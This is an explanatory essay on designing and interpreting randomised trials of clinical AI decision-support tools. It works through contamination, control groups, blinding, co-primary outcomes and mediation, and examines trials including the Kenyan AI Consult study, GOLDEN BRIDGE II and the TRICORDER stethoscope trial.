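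Another inexpensive step is to test the AI with real clinicians and written cases. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of software that advises on patients who need a ventilator. Participants read cases that include a treatment recommendation from either the AI or the clinician in the case, without knowing which, according to what appears to be the study's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah. This is a harder comparison than random advice because the AI's recommendations have to be as good as a competent colleague's.

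### Choosing whom to randomise

Randomising individual patients is usually cheapest, but it risks contamination, in which doctors apply what they learn from the AI to patients in the control group. If contamination removes a share c of the difference between the groups, the trial needs 1 ÷ (1 − c)² times as many patients. A 10% loss requires 23% more patients, and a 30% loss requires about twice as many.

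Randomising clinicians avoids most contamination but multiplies the required sample size by the design effect, which was 1.4 or 2.8 in the earlier example of 90 patients per doctor. Randomising patients therefore requires fewer patients unless contamination removes more than about 15% of the difference between arms (for a design effect of 1.4) or 40% (for 2.8).

Enrolling more patients restores the trial's power but doesn't correct its estimate. If contamination removes a fifth of the difference between the arms, the trial will on average report four-fifths of the real benefit. This error is tolerable in a trial designed to show that AI is better, since it makes a false success less likely. But it is dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, because an AI that makes care worse will look closer to ordinary care than it is.

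*Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a trial in three American hospitals of patients whose clinicians were about to repeat a recent blood sugar test. The researchers considered randomising clinicians but chose to randomise patients, because they expected contamination to be rare and thought the extra statistical power mattered more. The same reasoning suits an AI that finds ECG patterns no doctor can see, since the doctor can learn little from it to reuse with other patients. It is less convincing for a language model that explains its advice.

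The Kenyan trial randomised clinical officers, who work in separate consulting rooms and got the AI through their own logins. Some mixing between the groups still occurred. Agweyu and colleagues report that more than one officer took part in 306 visits, and that a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the AI. The groups were also uneven within clinics, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, and another contributing 90 and 585. The researchers allowed for this in their analysis, but randomising officers separately within each clinic would have prevented much of the imbalance.

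Sometimes the unit of randomisation depends on how the software is installed. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a British trial that randomised 19 whole general practices, because every clinician in a practice could open the tool once it was installed. With so few practices, the two groups can easily differ by chance in ways that matter, such as staffing or how poor the area is. Pairing similar practices before randomising them reduces this risk.

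*Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the level at which care changes. Researchers can randomise individual clinicians if each can use the new system independently, but they need larger units if its use depends on a shared team, supervisor or computer system. By this rule, researchers testing a sepsis alert that a whole ward sees should randomise wards or hospitals.

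Another option is a crossover trial, in which the same clinicians work with the AI for one period and without it for another. This design is efficient, but *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians learn from the AI may carry over into the period without it. Clinicians may also lose some skill while using the AI, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy centres. In either case, the period without AI would no longer represent ordinary care.

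### Choosing what the control group gets

Random advice did no harm in the sepsis study because nobody's treatment depended on it, but it would be unethical in live care. If a random alert flagged 65 of 1,000 hospital patients, as many as the sepsis alert in the first example, it would flag only one or two of the 20 patients with sepsis. Staff would look into more than 60 false alarms and might be wrongly reassured about the other 18 or 19 patients with sepsis. Those patients would face this risk with no prospect of benefit, and their clinicians would have to believe the advice was real.

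A sham system can be acceptable when a false alert does very little harm. In colonoscopy, a false alert mostly leads the doctor to take a second look at bowel wall they are already examining. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a sham with real patients in a Chinese hospital in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*. An observer watched the output of either the real or the sham system on a second monitor that no one else could see, and told the doctor about each alert. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 34% of 484 patients with the real system and 28% of 478 with the sham (odds ratio 1.36, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

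Such trials are rare. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, found 39 randomised trials published up to July 2021, and by Gao and colleagues' count only two of them used a sham. When a sham would be unsafe, researchers can choose from several other controls:

| Control group gets | What the comparison shows | Main drawback |
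|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | The whole effect of introducing the AI | Includes any benefit of simply being prompted |
| The hospital's existing alert | Whether the AI is better than what staff have now | If both do equally well, neither may be helping |
| A neutral prompt, such as a request to record whether the patient might have sepsis | Whether the AI's information adds anything to a reminder | The prompt is not part of ordinary care |
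| A colleague's second opinion | Whether the AI is as useful as another clinician | Expensive, and slow in an emergency |

With any of these, researchers can also run the AI silently in the control group, which allows the comparison of flagged patients described earlier.

An AI that does no better than random advice could still improve clinical outcomes, although Gao and colleagues argue that it would have little or no effect on them. If reminding doctors to think about sepsis saves lives, an alert that reminds them is useful even if its predictions are worthless, though a hospital could get the same benefit from a cheaper reminder. Ordinary care is therefore the right control for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, while a neutral prompt is better for a developer who wants to know whether the predictions are worth improving.

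Adding a third group can show how much the results depend on how a hospital introduces the AI. Stevens, Mills and colleagues (2023), in *Design of a dual randomized trial in a type 2 hybrid effectiveness—implementation study*, recommend at least three groups for trials that test both a treatment and a way of getting staff to use it. In a trial of a sepsis alert, some hospitals could have the alert with regular staff coaching, some the alert with only brief training, and some no alert. Comparing coaching with brief training would show whether coaching makes clinicians respond to more alerts. Comparing the coached hospitals with those without the alert would show whether the alert and coaching together help patients.

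This design would suit medical AI well, because the software's effect depends so much on whether staff use it. But it is expensive because it needs more hospitals. With equal groups, each comparison uses only two-thirds of them. Stevens and colleagues searched six years of four journals and found no published results from a trial that met their definition.

### Deciding who is blinded

Clinicians in live trials usually know whether they have the AI, and this can change how they work. *Computer-aided Detection in Routine Colonoscopy Practice* (2023) points out that doctors in the randomised colonoscopy trials knew the hypothesis and must have realised that they could influence the result. They may have examined the bowel more carefully when the AI was on. In routine use, doctors might instead examine it less carefully because they trust the software to catch what they miss. The trial with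 the sham system is reassuring because it found a benefit even though doctors didn't know which system they had.

When researchers can't hide the AI from doctors, they can still withhold other information. In the multi-centre colonoscopy trial *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, doctors knew whether the AI was on but not what the study was about. Patients, data collectors and analysts did not know the group assignments. This probably helps a little, though a doctor whose polyp detector is switched on and off all day can guess the aim.

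Blinding matters most for outcomes that require judgement, such as whether a diagnosis was correct. In the Kenyan trial, the patients, the assistants who phoned them and the physicians who judged treatment failures were all blinded. A trial that measures both clinician performance and patient outcomes may have stronger evidence for one than for the other. For example, if unblinded clinicians try harder when they use the AI, their measured performance can improve a lot while deaths hardly change.

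Researchers also have to decide whether to tell clinicians how accurate the AI is. If a trial is meant to predict what will happen in ordinary use, clinicians should get the information they would have after their hospital bought the product. Hiding the AI's accuracy is useful mainly in a study of how clinicians respond to advice.

### Testing two primary outcomes

A trial can record both outcomes but lack the power to test both. In the San Diego trial of feedback on sepsis care, compliance with SEP-1 was 82.9% with the AI and 70.1% without it, a difference that chance would not easily explain, according to Clinical Trials Arena. But the trial had only 301 patients, so it could provide very little evidence about its secondary outcome, death in hospital. Detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 12%, for example, would take about 4,100 patients, even before allowing for clustering.

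Researchers who want firm conclusions about both clinicians and patients can name two primary outcomes. They then need a rule for what counts as success.

The strictest rule is that both outcomes must improve. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, because an AI that fails to improve one of the outcomes has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. However, requiring both tests to succeed lowers the trial's power. If the AI improves both outcomes and the trial has 80% power for each, the chance that both tests succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the results are independent. If the results tend to go up and down together, the chance is between 0.64 and 0.80. Reaching 0.80 with independent results requires about 89% power for each outcome, which takes about 31% more patients.

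Yang, Moerbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints*, note that trials in ordinary care quite often have two such outcomes but that researchers seldom allow for this when calculating sample size. For medical AI, the loss of power may be smaller than the figure of 0.64 implies, because that figure applies when both outcomes need a trial of the same size, and a clinician measure usually needs far fewer patients than deaths do. Detecting the improvement in prompt antibiotics in the Thai trial takes about 1,000 patients. A trial with 24,000 patients, enough to detect the drop in deaths in the Taiwanese ECG trial, would almost certainly detect that improvement too, so its chance of success on both outcomes would be close to 80%, the same as for deaths alone.

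Under another rule, the trial succeeds if either outcome improves. If each outcome were tested at 5%, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% with independent results. Researchers therefore split the 5% between the outcomes, often equally. Testing at 2.5% takes about 21% more patients than testing at 5%. If the split is instead 4% for deaths and 1% for the clinician measure, testing deaths takes only about 7% more patients. The clinician measure then needs about 49% more, but a trial large enough to test deaths will already have them.

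Researchers can also test the outcomes in a fixed order. They test the first at 5%, and test the second, also at 5%, only if the first succeeds. They don't need to split the 5% between the outcomes, because a false positive on the second can happen only if the first has succeeded. The table applies the three rules to some possible results, with the clinician measure first in the fixed order.

| Clinician measure | Patient outcome | Both must succeed | Either may succeed, 2.5% each | Fixed order |
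|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03 | p = 0.04 | Success | No success | Success on both |
| p = 0.001 | p = 0.20 | No success | Success for clinicians | Success for clinicians |
| p = 0.20 | p = 0.01 | No success | Success for patients | No success |

The same p-values can mean success under one rule and failure under another, so researchers have to commit to a rule before they see any results. The last row shows the danger of testing the clinician measure first. Patients did better, perhaps because the alert led to closer monitoring and the researchers had timed only antibiotics, but the researchers can't formally claim a benefit. Testing the patient outcome first avoids this, but then they can't formally claim an effect on clinicians unless the trial shows a clear effect on patients. If an AI works through one well-defined action, such as ordering a scan, testing that action first is reasonable.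 If it could help in several ways, splitting the error rate is safer.

Statisticians disagree about whether two primary outcomes always require a correction for multiple testing. Stevens and colleagues leave the question open for their three-group design, in which each outcome has its own control group and is used to answer a separate question. The case for treating those tests like two separate trials is fairly good, but it is weaker when a company compares one AI with one control group and will advertise whichever outcome improves. Secondary outcomes also need some safeguard against false findings. According to Critical Care Reviews, the SCREEN researchers controlled the false discovery rate for theirs, which limits the expected share of apparent findings that are false.

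A trial can also require the software to benefit clinicians but only to avoid serious harm to patients. This suits software that saves time or reduces unnecessary tests. If 4% of patients die under ordinary care and the researchers want to rule out an increase of one percentage point, they need about 12,000 patients, half as many as they would need to detect the drop in deaths seen in the Taiwanese trial. But an increase of one percentage point would mean a quarter more deaths, which few patients would accept to save doctors time. Ruling out an increase of half a point would take about 48,000 patients.

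### How much of the effect went through clinicians

When a trial finds that AI changed both clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes, it is natural to ask whether one caused the other. Mediation analysis divides the AI's effect on patients into a part that goes through a particular clinician measure and a part that doesn't. Suppose a trial of a sepsis alert has these results:

| | Control | AI |
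|---|---|---|
| Patients given antibiotics within an hour | 60% | 70% |
| Deaths among patients with prompt antibiotics | 10% | 9.5% |
| Deaths among the other patients | 15% | 14.5% |
| All deaths | 12% | 11% |

In both groups, the death rate is five percentage points lower among patients who get antibiotics promptly. With the AI, 10 more patients in every 100 get them promptly. Prompt antibiotics therefore seem to account for 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points of the one-point drop in the death rate. The other half would come from something else, such as closer monitoring.

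The trial randomised the alert, so it gives fair estimates of the alert's effects on prompt antibiotics and on deaths. But clinicians decided who got antibiotics quickly, and those patients may differ from the others in ways that affect survival. The table would look the same whether the true benefit of prompt antibiotics was above, below or equal to the five-point difference. If the sickest patients get antibiotics soonest because their illness is obvious, the difference understates the benefit. The true benefit might be 10 points, which would explain the whole drop in deaths. If well-staffed wards give antibiotics sooner and also save more patients in other ways, the true benefit might be one point, which would explain only a tenth of the drop.

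The problem is just as bad when the measure is whether clinicians followed the AI's advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the AI's outputs with red alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Comparing outcomes across these three groups would not show how much following the advice helped, for the same reason the TREWS death figures are hard to interpret.

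Researchers can adjust for differences recorded before the alert, such as age and blood pressure on arrival, but not for unrecorded ones. Adjusting for things that happened after the alert is risky. If the alert leads nurses to check on patients more often, the extra checks may both speed up antibiotics and prevent deaths in other ways. Leaving the checks out of the analysis makes faster antibiotics look more important than they are, while adjusting for them in the usual way removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. Researchers should at least report how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

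A better approach is to randomise something that changes clinicians' behaviour. Some wards could get the alert alone, and others the alert plus a phone call from a nurse whenever nobody responds within 15 minutes. If the calls lead to faster antibiotics and fewer deaths, the trial shows that getting staff to respond saves lives. Antibiotics may not account for all of the benefit, though, since a doctor who answers the call may also give fluids or move the patient to intensive care.

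## Reading results when clinician and patient outcomes disagree

A trial may find that clinicians did better with an AI but their patients did not, or the reverse. Often both results are right, and the disagreement points to a weak step between the software and the patient. The disagreement can also come from a poor choice of measure, or from a trial too small to detect a change in one of the two outcomes.

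### What the reviews have found

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease and stroke. In 22, the AI met its primary outcome, which was usually a process measure or another outcome that did not directly measure patients' health, such as time to treatment or the number of new diagnoses. All six trials that timed a procedure reported that it was faster with AI.

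Only three of the 31 trials had what doctors call a hard primary outcome: death from any cause, new strokes and heart attacks, or the return of an irregular heartbeat. All three succeeded. This record therefore mainly shows that researchers have rarely measured such outcomes, rather than that AI trials fail when they do.

Results from intensive care seem less encouraging. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, five testing AI and five testing other computerised advice. Eight trials reported an improvement in at least one process measure, but only two reported fewer deaths.

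Munoz and colleagues found that two of the ten trials reported fewer deaths, but this count can't establish that better processes in intensive care seldom save lives. A trial that reports several process measures has several chances to find an improvement in one of them, and detecting a difference in deaths takes far more patients. If all ten systems saved lives but each trial had only a 20% chance of detecting it, then on average two of the ten trials would report fewer deaths. The count would be the same if two systems worked very well and the other eight did nothing for patients.

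Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of general hospital and primary care. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

Patients' health was even less prominent in an earlier review. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) counted 86 trials published up to November 2023. In 46 of them, the primary outcome was how much disease the AI or its users found, or how accurately they found it. The primary result was favourable in 70 of the 86 trials, but Han and colleagues warn that researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials, so the true success rate is probably lower.

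### Better notes without a clear benefit to patients

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is one of the first randomised trials to test whether a language model helps patients as well as clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and 103 clinical officers treated them with or without the tool. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a result in the two groups, where 1 means no difference.

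| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Better with AI if |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of the recorded diagnosis | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) | Above 1 |
| Experts' rating of the recorded treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | Above 1 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) | Above 1 |
| Starting treatment for newly found high blood pressure | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) | Above 1 |
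| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Below 1 |

The last row is the primary outcome, for which the adjusted figures favour the AI but the raw figures slightly favour the control group. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), an odds ratio of 1.08. News reports of the trial reflect this discrepancy. NPR described a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw percentages.

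The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. A made-up example with two clinics shows how this happens:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

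Failures are a quarter less common with AI in each clinic but more common with AI in the combined figures, because most of the AI patients went to the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. In the real trial, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, and another supplied 7% and 16%.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, because it mostly compares patients at the same clinic, and the AI can't affect which clinic a patient attends. But it depends on a statistical model, and some clinics provide little data for it. At the clinic with only 24 control patients, a failure rate of 2% would mean about half an expected failure. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of the others.

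The AI may still have helped patients. The researchers estimated that it led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 13 fewer to one more. That interval just about rules out the halving of failures that the trial was designed to detect, but not a smaller benefit. At four cents per patient for the AI, preventing five failures per 1,000 would cost $8 per failure, not counting the rest of the software and the training.

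Both adjusted estimates favour the AI and differ mainly in precision, so it isn't clear that the clinician and patient results disagree. They would disagree only if the patient result were precise enough to rule out the benefit expected from better decisions. That benefit is tiny for a tool that changes care in a small share of visits.

#### What the two measures contained

The patient outcome in this trial, treatment failure, partly measured clinician performance. It included inappropriate prescriptions, missed diagnoses, and late or missed referrals, as judged by a panel of family physicians. If the AI prevented only wrong prescriptions that would have done no harm, the patient outcome would improve even though no patient was better off.

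The outcome could also miss benefits. Researchers learned about failures by phoning patients three and 14 days after the visit, so they would not count an error that nobody had noticed by then. NPR describes a visit, apparently after the trial, in which the tool prompted a clinical officer to check the heart of a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She says the child would have gone home without the alert. If that had happened during the trial and the baby had seemed fine for the next two weeks, researchers would have recorded no failure.

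The clinician measure has the weakness described earlier for rated notes. The software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the patient's record, so the experts may have been grading the AI's writing along with the officer's judgement. A better written plan may well lead to better treatment, but the patient may also go home with the same medication they would have received anyway.

The trial's other results give some idea of which happened. Researchers found no clear improvement in prescriptions or diagnoses for the particular conditions they examined, and several estimates slightly favoured the control group. These comparisons were small, so they don't rule out an improvement. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, a saving greater than the cost of the AI. That result is hard to explain by good writing, but the researchers thought of the analysis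 after the trial.

Officers also seem to have left much of the advice unused. Experts considered about 92% of the red-alert messages they reviewed safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers fully followed fewer than one in five of them. The experts thought officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28% of cases.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the Birmingham release that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better on their own, so improved reasoning changes few outcomes. The clinics also had regular audits and feedback before they adopted the AI, which left less to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but they assume that care improved. The trial is good evidence that officers with AI Consult produce better records, and weaker evidence that they treat patients differently. Researchers could check whether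 treatment also improved by asking experts to judge the tests, drugs and referrals each patient received, without seeing the notes.

### Fewer strokes after a small change in care

In the Chinese GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial, the measure of care quality barely changed, but patients did clearly better. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports on 21,603 people admitted to 77 hospitals within a week of an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel. At 38 hospitals, software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments. The other 39 gave usual care. The primary outcome was a new vascular event, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease.

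| | With AI | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended steps completed | 91.4% | 89.8% | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |
| New vascular event within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% | Hazard ratio 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |

Disability, deaths from any cause and bleeding did not clearly differ.

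Dividing the change in patients' outcomes by the change in care is a useful check on such results. According to NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*, the quality score covers eight steps early in the hospital stay and five at discharge. Staff omitted 76 applicable steps per 100 patients under usual care and 65 with the AI, so the AI group received about 11 more steps per 100 patients. It also had about one fewer vascular event per 100 patients, or roughly one fewer event for every 11 additional steps.

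If the extra steps explain the whole difference, about one in ten of them prevented a stroke, a heart attack or a vascular death within three months. But only about four in every 100 control patients had one of these events. Even if each extra step removed an average patient's entire risk, 11 steps would prevent about 0.4 events, well under half of the difference. Either the extra steps went to patients at unusually high risk, or something else caused at least part of the difference.

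The score may not show the changes that mattered. It counts every step equally, so the average can stay almost flat while a few important treatments become much more common. News Minimalist's *AI decision support reduces stroke patients' subsequent vascular events* (2024), a summary of a conference report by MedPage Today, mentions more prescribing of statins, anticoagulants, and pairs of drugs that prevent clots, which are the treatments most likely to prevent another stroke. The software's classification of causes may also have helped doctors choose the right drug for each patient, and the score might not distinguish that drug from a less suitable one. This explanation seems the most promising, and separate results for each drug would test it.

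Physicians in the AI group also received training along with the software, and the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024) describes the intervention as "multifaceted". Doctors newly trained in stroke prevention may explain the drugs better or arrange closer follow-up, and neither would raise the score. In that case the benefit is real, but a hospital that installs the software without the training may not get all of it.

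Bias could also explain the result. Everyone knew which hospitals had the AI, and hospitals learned their assigned group before enrolling patients. Staff could have unintentionally enrolled slightly healthier patients at the AI hospitals or looked less hard for new events there. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) describes 80 randomised hospitals, three more than appear in the results. BMJ Group notes that care after discharge may have differed between the hospitals and lists a technology company among the trial's funders.

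Chance differences between hospitals are a less likely explanation. When the researchers treated each hospital, rather than each patient, as a single result, events were still about one percentage point less common with the AI (confidence interval 0.4 to 2 points).

Most disability after a stroke comes from the first stroke, which had already happened. That makes the lack of improvement in disability less odd than it looks, although a physician who rated the paper for a research digest found it "slightly anomalous". If 20% of patients are disabled or dead at three months, and one in three of the prevented events would have disabled or killed someone who was otherwise doing well, the 20% would fall to about 19.65%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 400,000 patients, about 20 times as many as the trial had, even before allowing for clustering.

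The drop in vascular events is fairly convincing, but nobody has yet explained it. Ong and colleagues pooled GOLDEN BRIDGE II with two smaller trials of AI that reads heart scans and found 26% fewer major events. This adds little support because more than nine in ten of the patients came from GOLDEN BRIDGE II, and the pooled result could be due to chance if any one of the three trials is left out. None of the 31 trials in their review used mediation analysis to examine how the AI might have worked.

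GOLDEN BRIDGE II also shows the risk of relying on clinician measures alone. If the researchers had recorded only the quality score, most hospitals would have seen a 1.6-point improvement and decided that the software wasn't worth the effort.

### A stethoscope that few doctors used

In the British TRICORDER trial, neither kind of outcome changed. Its AI stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals to check for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 general practices with about 1.55 million registered patients, and gave 96 of the practices stethoscopes and training.

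The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses, which measures what clinicians find. The researchers also compared how many patients were diagnosed in the community and how many through a hospital admission. Where patients are diagnosed is closer to a patient outcome, because finding heart failure early should spare people an emergency admission. After a year, neither outcome clearly differed with and without the stethoscopes. The rate of new diagnoses with them was 0.94 times the rate without them (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

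This is a much firmer negative result than the Kenyan one, because the interval excludes an increase in diagnoses of more than 2% (StatsChat, 2026). The trial gives clear evidence that a health service handing out these stethoscopes with similar training would not increase diagnoses by much.

The result is much weaker evidence about the stethoscope itself, because clinicians hardly used it. The 972 clinicians who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each over the year. Even if every examination was of a different patient, only 1.8% of the 701,933 people registered at those practices were examined with it. Most of those people did not need a heart examination, but about one recording a month per clinician is still very few. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that, after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or rarely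 used it. Pillay's *The algorithm is not enough* reports that five practices made 34% of all the recordings.

In Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, Kelshiker blames the extra steps the device added to a consultation and its poor connection to the practices' record systems.

The same article reports that patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as patients who were not. According to StatsChat, the enthusiastic early headlines came from a similar comparison presented at a conference in 2025. This kind of comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS death figures. Doctors chose whom to examine, and they are more likely to use the stethoscope when a patient is breathless or has swollen ankles.

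We can use the randomised result to test whether the device could have caused the doubling. If the examined patients had only an average risk of heart failure, they would account for about 1.8% of all diagnoses, and doubling their diagnoses would raise the total by about 1.8%, which is too small an increase for the trial to exclude. If their risk was five times the average, which seems modest for people with symptoms, they would account for about 9%, and doubling their diagnoses would raise the total by about 9%, an increase the trial does exclude. Most of the apparent doubling therefore probably reflects whom the doctors chose to examine.

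The device may still be useful where people use it. Ong and colleagues list a Nigerian trial that screened 1,195 women for heart weakness related to pregnancy. An AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of finding it (odds ratio 2.12), although the confidence interval ran from 1.05 to 4.27. In the American primary care trial, AI readings of ECGs that clinicians had ordered anyway also led to more diagnoses. These trials involved different patients, so they can't prove that convenience made the difference, but they fit Kelshiker's account.

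Using the stethoscope more would also produce more false alarms. Digital Health reports that two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. Before trying to increase use, researchers should find out how much time the follow-up tests took those patients and how much worry they caused.

### When both improve but nobody randomised

A study that finds improvement in both clinicians' actions and patients' outcomes can still be weaker evidence than any of these three trials. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes an evaluation of the Epic Deterioration Index, which appears to be the automatic hospital alert mentioned near the start. The software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and notifies the rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest risk category.

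The researchers compared 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 American hospitals before and after the alert was introduced. The share of hospital stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

Without adjustment, the odds of death fell by 24%. Adjusting for recorded differences between the earlier and later patients removed about a quarter of that drop, so the later patients were evidently at somewhat lower risk to begin with. Unrecorded differences could account for more of the drop.

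There were about 12 extra calls per 100 high-risk stays and, after adjustment, about three fewer deaths. If the calls explain the whole difference, roughly one in four extra calls saved a life. That would be a remarkably large effect, especially since transfers to intensive care did not clearly increase. The researchers credit a package of staff education, greater awareness and alerts. The figures would also include the effects of any other improvements at these hospitals over the same period.

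Neither result confirms the other, because one outside cause could produce both. A hospital that hires more critical care nurses may call the team more often and have fewer patient deaths, with or without an alert.

Studies with better comparisons make it more believable that this kind of alert helps patients. Taj and colleagues describe a system that 19 American hospitals introduced at different times, so researchers could compare hospitals that had it with hospitals still waiting for it. Remote nurses reviewed its scores. With the system, deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% less common, equivalent to three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. That study was not randomised either, but NEJM Journal Watch reports on a randomised trial covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. The system in that trial used machine learning to find warning signs in nurses' notes and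 measurements. In the units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others.

These were different systems with different staff responding, so their results can't confirm the 18% figure. The 11 hospitals could have obtained much stronger evidence at little extra cost by drawing lots for the order in which they switched on the alert.

### Choosing the next measurement

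The same pattern of results can have several causes, and the most useful next step is usually a measurement that tells them apart. Three rows of the table match none of these studies. In the first, clinicians' decisions improve but the patient result is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, which would be strong evidence that those decisions do little for patients. In the second, care appears to improve but harms patients, as happened with the heart rhythm drugs in CAST. In the third, neither outcome changes although clinicians use the AI often.

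| Clinicians' performance | Patients' outcomes | Likely causes | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Unclear, with a wide confidence interval (the Kenyan trial) | Too few patients, benefit limited to a few visits, or better notes without better care | The tests, drugs and referrals patients received, then outcomes in patients at higher risk |
| Better | No worthwhile benefit, with a narrow confidence interval | The extra diagnoses or treatments don't help these patients | The effect of treatment, randomised among the extra patients the AI finds |
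| Better | Worse | Overtreatment, or a process measure that rewards the wrong care | Each harm separately, among everyone whose care changed |
| Little change | Better (GOLDEN BRIDGE II) | A score that misses the important steps, training given with the software, or bias | Each treatment separately, and events counted by people who don't know the group |
| No change | No change, with low use (the AI stethoscope) | Extra work, poor connection to records, or little trust in the device | Use by clinician and by week, then a randomised test of an easier set-up |
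| No change | No change, with high use | The AI tells clinicians what they already know, or they ignore it | Clinicians' decisions just before and just after they see the advice |
| Better | Better, without randomisation (the deterioration alert) | The AI, other improvements at the same time, or healthier patients | Both outcomes again, while hospitals adopt the system in random order |
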